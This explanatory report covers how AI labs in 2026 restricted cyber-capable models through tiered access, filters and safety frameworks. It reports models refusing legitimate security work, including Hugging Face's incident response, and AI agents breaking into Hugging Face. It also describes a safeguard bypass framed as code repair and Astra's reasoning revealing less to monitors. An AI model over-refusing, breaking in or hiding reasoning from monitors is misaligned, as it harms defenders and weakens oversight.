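Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the effort Project Glasswing, promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to everyone eventually, but wanted better safeguards first.

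On 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. They reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). A week later, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the existing partners. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

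Anthropic had tested Fable's filters by offering rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. In over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work as if the safeguards did not exist. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. In another company's tests, Fable complied with none of the harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These tests used single requests, but a patient attacker would divide the work into many requests that look innocent.

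Access to the less restricted version has since widened. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security abilities through other security companies and created a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, it moved the Glasswing partners into Specialized Access. The verification programme now also covers a newer model, Mythos 5.2.

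### The export restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic turned both models off for all customers that day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But a company that sells AI through online accounts seldom knows its customers' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways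 to check customers' nationalities.

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the order, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government's letter gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Programmers make that request every day, but a model has to find a flaw to fix it, and an attacker can learn from the repair.

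Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. The company also argued that no lab can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

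This is a good argument if Anthropic described the report accurately. But Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back, and the government had presented its evidence to the company only verbally, so it was hard for outsiders to judge between them.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Analysts at Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the main lesson was that US approval of such models follows no set process.

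According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Anthropic announced that when Fable returned, it would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Paying Fable users therefore got a weaker model for those tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 but restricted some of its abilities. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In an internal test built around 20 serious flaws, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two zero-days.

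Two days before the release, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these "alpha testers" included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with this group and then extend access through its Daybreak Blue programme.

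Anthropic's public filters send suspicious requests to a weaker model, while OpenAI relies at least partly on training Astra to refuse them. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so some members of the public get a more cautious product than others.

OpenAI released Astra some weeks late because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It had paused the training of new models for two weeks and then spent longer on safety work. The delay may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing down a model specifically over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for misconduct whenever it uses tools for a customer, which takes considerable computing power. Astra's written reasoning is less useful to such monitors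 than its predecessor's because it is less likely to reveal incriminating information.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google had already restricted a smaller model in July, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced a version of its inexpensive Flash model for finding and fixing security flaws and offered it only to governments and trusted partners. The company also set up a scheme, described in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, that vets defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies and gives them early access to advanced models.

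Google announced its most powerful model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). At the time, only vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program could use it, and they got it without the usual cyber safeguards. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait, and AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described the model as withheld from the public for now.

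Google's changelog for its developer service lists Gemini 4 Argon as generally available on 13 October, so the restriction on the whole model lasted 13 days. The more permissive version remained restricted. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it separately from the public version as "Cyber Permissive", open only to approved members of the Fairwind Program.

All three companies have therefore settled on much the same arrangement, giving the public a restricted version of a very capable model and vetted defenders a less restricted one. They differ mainly in how long the public had to wait. Anthropic took 63 days to follow Mythos Preview with a public model of the same class, Google took 13, and OpenAI sold Astra to the public almost at once. A shorter wait is easier to justify if the filters on the public version are good, and by September the labs had more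 experience with them. But it also gave the labs less time to discover weaknesses in the filters before release.

### What defenders gained

By early June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). Google's Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

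These figures count discoveries, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Finding 10,000 flaws helps little if the people responsible can repair only a few hundred. CyberScoop described patching as a bottleneck and cited a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" for a while by attackers using AI.

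CyberScoop also noted that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product built on the public Opus 4.8 model. Defenders were thus already doing a lot of work with a weaker model that anyone can buy. As long as patching is slower than discovery, keeping the best flaw-finding model from most defenders probably harms them less than you would expect from the number of flaws it finds.

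### What the filters cost

In Anthropic's early data, the filters interfered in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This average is reassuring for users outside security, such as accountants, but it is almost no guide to how often the filters interrupted security workers. If 2% of all sessions were legitimate security work, the filters could interrupt every one of them and the overall figure could still be below 5%. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged at the launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable might turn away some legitimate security work.

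Customers complained, and on 1 September Anthropic announced looser filters. Medical and biological questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber-related ones per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). If the new filters stop as many attacks as the old ones did, then for the users who see roughly 60% fewer cyber-related interventions, most of the earlier ones prevented no attacks.

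OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cyber test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share that got through by about four-fifths. A model could refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything, but in OpenAI's wider safety tests, Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused harmless ones less often. For cybersecurity, however, Forlini reports that Astra might be too cautious and turn down a person who only wants to repair a flaw.

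A model that rarely refuses legitimate security requests can still block more defenders than attackers, because there are more defenders. If 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and a model refuses 91.5% of those and 5% of the legitimate ones, it stops about 92 attackers' requests and 495 defenders' requests. The refusals may still be worthwhile, since a refused defender usually loses some time while a successful attack can shut down a hospital. But the delay can do serious harm when the defender's work is urgent.

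Hugging Face was in that position in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Forlini, the company's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, and the models refused. Hugging Face said this forced it to turn to a Chinese open-weight model. Responding to a break-in often means examining the intruder's code and commands, which can be hard for a filter to distinguish from preparing an attack. The filters hindered the victim but not the attack, which came from another lab's agents. The open-weight model that helped would have helped an intruder just as readily, and such models trail the best closed ones by some months.

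Hugging Face's staff might have avoided this by getting verified beforehand. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for Defense Access, the level that covers incident response, within two days. That is quick for an identity check but far too slow for a company that applies during an attack. The companies most likely to apply that late are those that did not expect to need a security model, and they are also likely to have the weakest defences.

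### Who should get the unrestricted model

The labs' main argument for vetting is that defenders need a head start. Anthropic expects other developers, including some who won't restrict their models, to reach similar skills before long. Old software contains a large but limited number of flaws, so each one defenders repair before then leaves attackers with fewer to use. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds that defenders without access to Google's programme might have to rely on smaller open-weight models that struggle with complicated repairs.

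A thirteen-day head start may be enough for a large software company to repair its worst flaws, but many hospitals would not install the repairs in that time. The head start also protects only software that a vetted organisation maintains, which is a reason to extend access to the volunteers who maintain widely used free programs. Anthropic has tried to do this with credits and donations.

A common objection is that vetting favours large firms. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, and most of them were among the largest companies in technology and finance. Axios called the labs cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that has the model can find flaws faster than a competitor that doesn't, so Anthropic's decision may determine which of them wins a contract.

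The October rules partly address this objection. An independent researcher can now get Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. Red Team Access, which covers offensive work, is harder to get. Individuals cannot apply for it, though much of the skill in finding flaws belongs to people who work alone. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the limits as hindering both offensive researchers and ordinary defenders.

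These requirements make sense because anyone can claim to be a tester, and a criminal could quickly register a company. Evidence of a year in business and of past customers is hard to fake, but honest newcomers don't have it either. Anthropic could reduce the unfairness by letting newcomers test systems, but only those they have proved they own. Large firms would keep an advantage in testing other people's systems, where the danger is greater.

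Restricting a model can also help to sell it. OODA Loop's brief accuses Anthropic of marketing Mythos as "some kind of doomsday cybermachine" that only carefully vetted users can have. Exclusivity makes a product more desirable, and news that a model is too dangerous to release also publicizes its capabilities. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so warnings about AI-assisted attacks also advertise something it sells.

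Developers have confirmed and patched flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, so Anthropic's warnings are not just advertising. Axios also relays a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, which suggests they didn't think the talk was good for business. Another investor found the warnings credible.

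A lab can sincerely believe that a model is dangerous and still profit from saying so. Its motives matter less than whether it applies restrictions when they cost it money. The record on this is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public while it lacked filters it trusted, giving up sales of its best model. It loosened the filters after complaints about Fable, which was good for business and may also have been right, since many of the interruptions had been mistakes. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if labs published how many attacks and how many legitimate requests each new version of their filters stopped.

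## How labs weigh benefit against misuse

To decide whether a filter is worthwhile, a lab needs to know how many attacks the filter stops and how many legitimate requests it blocks, and to have some idea of how harmful the attacks are and how valuable the requests are. Anderljung and Hazell combine these factors in a formula, which helps explain why some restrictions are much easier to justify than others. The labs' own safety frameworks instead set limits for a few extreme dangers and leave most other harms to ordinary product decisions.

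### The misuse-use test

Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

score = value ratio × targetedness

The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, before any restriction:

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Both the harm and the value of a capability include effects on people other than its users. For example, academics who study a model help society understand the model's flaws, so shutting them out hurts society as well as their own work.

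Targetedness measures how much more a restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use:

targetedness = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (share of harm removed from a caught misuse / share of value removed from a caught use)

The second half is there because catching a request does not always stop it. A scammer may get part of what he wanted before the filter cuts off the response, and a novelist whose request is refused may rephrase it and lose only a minute.

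Anderljung and Hazell's formula for targetedness matches the definition above, but in one sentence of their paper they invert it, dividing the percentage loss of legitimate value by the percentage reduction in harm. The formula is the right version, because a restriction that spares legitimate users should get a higher score.

The score multiplies out to the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a restriction does more good than damage when its score is above 1.

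Suppose that a service has 1,000 legitimate uses worth 1 unit each, and one misuse that costs 500 units. The value ratio is

(1 / 1,000) × (500 / 1) = 0.5

so the service does twice as much good as harm. The lab builds a filter that flags 80% of misuse and 2% of legitimate use. It stops 90% of the harm in the misuse it flags, and destroys all the value of the legitimate uses it flags:

targetedness = (0.80 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 1.00) = 36

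score = 0.5 × 36 = 18

On average the filter prevents 360 units of harm and costs legitimate users 20, so it easily passes.

If the lab has no such filter and instead halves the capability for everyone, it halves both the harm and the value, so targetedness is 1 and the score is 0.5. The lab would prevent 250 units of harm but lose 500 units of value. If the misuse did 5,000 units of harm, the value ratio would be 5 and the same measure would pass, because it would prevent 2,500 units of harm for the same loss of value.

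When a capability is itself the hazard, limiting it also limits legitimate use. Making generated images less realistic, for example, affects advertisers and swindlers about equally, so targetedness stays near 1 and the restriction is justified only if misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an app made for undressing people in photographs, as an example of a product whose harm outweighs its benefits. The harm from a general image generator probably doesn't outweigh its benefits.

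Targetedness can be below 1, because a swindler can put up with an agent that fails too often for a company to use. If making an agent less reliable destroyed 80% of its legitimate value and only 40% of the harm, targetedness would be 0.5, and the change would be justified only if the total harm were more than twice the total benefit.

A good filter makes a blunt reduction even harder to justify. Without the filter, halving the capability is worthwhile once misuse causes more than 1,000 units of harm. The filter raises that threshold to 3,500 because it removes most of the harm and keeps nearly all of the legitimate value.

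A score above 1 also doesn't make a restriction the best one available. Suppose the lab tightens its filter until it flags 95% of misuse and 20% of legitimate use. At the original harm of 500 units per misuse, the stricter filter prevents 427.5 units of harm and destroys 200 of value, which is a passing score of about 2.1. But compared with the first filter, it prevents only 67.5 more units of harm and destroys 180 more of value, so the tightening itself scores below 1. A lab should therefore apply the test to each tightening separately.

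Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that come later, when someone can see what a person has done with a model. A model's maker can hardly tell a fraudulent email from a marketing one as the user writes it, but the recipient's email service can check whether the sender is imitating one of the recipient's contacts. They favour restricting the capability when later defences are weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users, as with an invisible watermark.

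### What the formula leaves out

Rare catastrophes are hard to fit into an average, partly because nobody has good data on a disaster that has never happened. If we replace the misuse that does 500 units of harm with a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that does 5 million, the expected harm and the score stay the same. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the value ratio rises from 0.5 to 5, and halving the capability passes the test. The decision would depend on a probability that experts could easily get wrong by a factor of ten. People may also reasonably accept a loss larger than the expected harm to avoid a disaster from which they could not recover.

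A filter that catches 80% of attempts is weak protection against someone who needs to succeed only once. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A lab can do much better by closing the account after the first few flagged requests, provided the attacker can't easily open another.

Labs seldom know how many of their users are malicious. The first filter above is worthwhile as long as the total harm is more than about 28 units, far below the assumed 500, so the number of malicious users hardly affects the decision to adopt it. That number matters a great deal when deciding whether to halve the capability. The more targeted a restriction is, the less a lab needs to know about misuse before adopting it.

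The formula also adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them. A lab earns money from legitimate use, while most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. Suppose the lab receives a fifth of the value of each use as revenue and bears a hundredth of the harm through fines and lost reputation. The first filter would then save the lab 3.6 units and cost it 4, giving a score of 0.9. The lab would lose money on a filter that scores 18 for society as a whole. The lost benefits can also be concentrated among a few users. If the blocked 2% of requests all come from nurses asking about overdoses, the service is useless to those nurses even if the average looks good.

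Some harms can't sensibly be weighed against benefits. Few people would accept that any number of attractive holiday pictures could make up for a sexual image of a real child. For such harms, a lab can ignore the value ratio and use targetedness to find the preventive measure that affects other users least.

Finally, a safeguard costs money to run. One that prevents 360 units of harm but causes 20 units of lost use is not worth using if running it costs 400. These costs can be large. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

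In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell listed real estimates of misuse-use tradeoffs as research that still needed doing. The few figures they had included those for an OpenAI program that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Used as a filter, it would have a targetedness of about 2.9 if it affected both kinds of text equally, so it would be worthwhile only if the harm from AI-written text were more than about a third of the benefit.

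### OpenAI's procedure

The labs' frameworks limit how much risk is acceptable instead of scoring benefit against risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should not release a model whose risks are too high, however useful it is. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The procedure begins with automated tests. OpenAI tries to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it good tools. Staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

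The group then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. At the High threshold, a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. At the Critical threshold, it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

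A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI will do about each, how well those measures work and what risk remains. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that attackers won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is one of the few places in the procedure where the product's usefulness counts.

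The group only advises. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI said the committee has the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved.

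The procedure includes people who can stop a launch, but the person who normally decides is also responsible for the company's revenue. The standard is also vague, because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" without a required level of assurance.

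### Google's and Anthropic's procedures

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and from models that evade control. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. Google sets an alert threshold a little below each one, because a model might otherwise cross the main threshold between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close the danger is and plans its response.

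If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and tries to break them. It then estimates the remaining risk from how well the safeguards worked, how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and what comparable public models already allow. Staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, Google requires a safety case before a public release but not before its own employees use the model.

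Google is less specific than OpenAI about who decides. An "appropriate governance function" must approve the release, but the framework does not name the people or committee, or anyone who could overrule them. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Google is more open than OpenAI about weighing benefits, since it wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

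Anthropic has changed its procedure the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide those protections in time. Under the May 2025 version, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy and made the final decisions with the chief executive.

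Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July and is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explains that these reports come every three to six months and cover threats, safeguards and past decisions. They are supposed to describe a model's total risk, even when the model adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's existing safeguards for dangerous models stay in force.

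Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust also has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has promised it regular briefings. These powers help the trust examine Anthropic's decisions but don't let it reverse them.

### How the procedure worked for Astra

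The development of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is the most detailed public example of a framework in use. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

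On 18 August, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. Under the new rules, if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is false, they stop the process that caused it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, and the company released it two days later.

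The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI does not seem to have followed the order it had planned. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could argue that the stricter controls of August met that promise. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, offered only early guidelines for training and said that a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI had released Astra, a Critical model, more than three weeks earlier and was already selling it.

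A threshold also has no effect until somebody notices that a model is near it. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was not under the new kind of monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The safest response is to monitor every capable model from the start, which OpenAI now requires for training runs on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

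There is some doubt about who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Harms that the frameworks do not cover

Fake sexual images, cloned voices and ordinary fraud do enormous damage in total, but each case falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If the average victim of a fake suffered harm equivalent to $10,000, it would take 20 million victims to reach $200 billion, about the minimum that would count as severe. Even then, the harm would probably have built up too slowly for OpenAI to track it.

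OpenAI handles realistic fakes through its usage rules, filters and investigations rather than its Preparedness Framework. Its general safety page lists deepfakes alongside child safety, bias and elections, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies. The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover persuasion either, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation. Google likewise handles risks below its thresholds through its wider responsibility practices.

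The frameworks do not require anyone to test how convincing a new image model's fakes are, or to show an adviser before launch that the safeguards work. Realism therefore has the least formal procedure, even though it is where product quality and harm are most closely linked. Ordinary product policy can still be strict, and a product team can react to complaints much faster than a committee can revise a framework.

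### ChatGPT's adult mode

In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT that would have allowed sexual conversations. The company worried that users would become unhealthily dependent on the feature and that children would gain access to it. Investors considered it a risky distraction from more profitable business software. In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora for similar commercial reasons.

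The worry about children was how often an age check would fail. The same conversation could be acceptable for an adult and harmful for a child, so a filter based only on the words would have been no use. Suppose that 20 million adults and 2 million children try to use the feature, and the age check stops 90% of the children but also wrongly stops 5% of the adults. Its targetedness is 18 (90% divided by 5%), yet it still lets in 200,000 children.

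The misuse-use test would strongly favour having this check rather than none. But to decide whether to launch at all, OpenAI had to compare the 19 million adults who benefit with the 200,000 children who might be harmed, even with the check in place. On these figures, shelving the feature is right if the average harm to a child is more than 95 times the average benefit to an adult.

A stricter check might let in only 1% of the children, or 20,000, but wrongly turn away 25% of the adults, or 5 million. Those adults could prove their age with an official document, though many would not want to link their passport to a sexual chatbot. Even a perfect age check would not help adults who became dependent on the chatbot.

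OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision, so the decision is weak evidence that the company would give up a profitable feature because of a safeguard's error rate. It is better evidence that error rates matter most when a product has a very large number of users, because even a small percentage of them can be many people.

### How often a review changes a launch

None of the three companies appears to publish how many launches its reviewers examine or how many they change, so outsiders can't calculate how often reviews lead to changes and have to rely on individual cases. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not take the model back after release (Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*). It released the model the following month. In 2026 it slowed Astra and cancelled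 GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. But OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

These cases show that safety concerns sometimes delay or stop a product. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because companies choose which delays to announce and have good reason to announce the ones that make them look careful. Reviewers may also have changed many other launches without outsiders noticing, for instance by requiring a stronger filter a week before release.

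Even an exact rate would be ambiguous. If reviewers changed only one launch in 50, they might be too weak to object, or developers might be preparing good safeguards because they expect a review. It would be more useful to know how often a company's leaders overrule their advisers. OpenAI already lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation about its capability level, with exceptions for sensitive information. If it published those summaries beside each launch decision, outsiders could start counting how often leaders rejected the group's advice.

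## Deliberate limits on what a model or product can do

Reviewers who doubt that a product is safe can ask for a better filter, a later launch, or a product that does less. To limit a product, a developer can leave a function out from the start, keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to be worse at a skill, or sell only part of what the finished model can do. Early limits are usually harder for an attacker to undo than late ones, but they are more of a gamble because the developer has to choose them before learning how customers would have used the missing ability.

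### Face recognition

General-purpose face recognition can identify a stranger from a picture, which helps stalkers as well as detectives. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference that Google had built face recognition software and decided not to release it. He was worried about people combining it with mobile phone tracking. In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

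Google still grouped the faces in users' own photo albums, and it later let approved media companies search their footage for celebrities. These narrower functions kept much of the value, since most people only want to find pictures of family and friends. The refusal was a greater loss for a police officer looking for a missing child, or for a blind person who wants to know who has just come into the room.

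Google kept to its decision for years, but other companies sold what it had held back. Amazon was supplying face recognition to American police by 2018. Clearview AI, a small start-up, copied more than three billion photographs from social networks and other websites and built a search engine for faces. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. PimEyes offered a similar search to anyone who paid for a subscription.

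Google's decision to withhold face search therefore kept it scarce for nine years at most. The decision may still have prevented some harm, because Google had far more users than Clearview and could have put the feature on most of the world's phones.

### Sexual and violent images

OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, which made the model less able to produce such scenes. The company chose to filter out too much rather than too little because it judged that adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it.

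The filters also affected harmless pictures. They removed more images of women than of men, probably in part because so many pictures of women on the web are sexualised. Captions containing the word "woman" became 14% rarer and those containing "man" only 6% rarer, so a model trained on the remaining images would have drawn too few women. OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of those images more weight in training. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* notes that OpenAI used the same kind of filtering for DALL-E 3, and that a developer can only filter this way before training a model. If the filter turns out to be too strict, the developer has to train again.

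OpenAI's rival Stability AI released its first Stable Diffusion model a few months after DALL-E 2, with open weights and with sexual images in its training data. For version 2.0, in November 2022, the company used a strict filter to remove those images. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had also discarded many non-sexual pictures of them. The strict limit had removed part of what customers wanted, and two weeks after version 2.0 the company released version 2.1, trained further with a looser filter.

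### Hazardous biology

Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of a product, at least when the training data is labeled. Evo 2, an open-weight model that the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns from text. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, but kept those of viruses that infect only bacteria. When they tested the model on the excluded viruses, its predictions were little better than guesses.

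This limit doesn't hinder people who want to know whether a mutation in a human gene causes disease. It does hinder researchers who study how human viruses evolve, and probably those who design gene therapies, because these often use a harmless human virus as the carrier. Later training can also restore some of what the developers removed, and because the weights are public, the developers can't watch for this or prevent it.

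Language models are a harder case because nobody has labelled the web pages they train on. A page about a virus may be a news story, a school lesson or a laboratory method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes a two-step filter. The first step kept any document containing fewer than two terms from a list, which was over 90% of the total. A small classifier then checked whether the remaining documents were really about the hazardous subject. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

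They then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged, about 8% of the total.

To test the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They found that always picking the longest of the four options got 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so a model could do well without any knowledge of biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the options are never shown side by side, and measured how likely the model rated each one separately.

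The filtered models did no better than chance in the second format. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, as intended, though a method applied after training lowered those scores slightly more. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading.

Filtering proved most useful when someone trained the model further. Methods applied after training tend to hide knowledge rather than delete it, and even further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles undid them. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. These models also withstood deliberate retraining on the missing subject for more than ten times as long as models protected by the other methods, although enough retraining can still restore some of the knowledge. Filtering is about as durable as any known limit on an open-weight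 model.

A filtered model can still use information it is given, and it did so well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could therefore find some of the information it lacks, though its user could have found the same pages without it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could take advantage of this weakness by connecting the model to a specialist library for vetted users only, which would be a form of tiered access.

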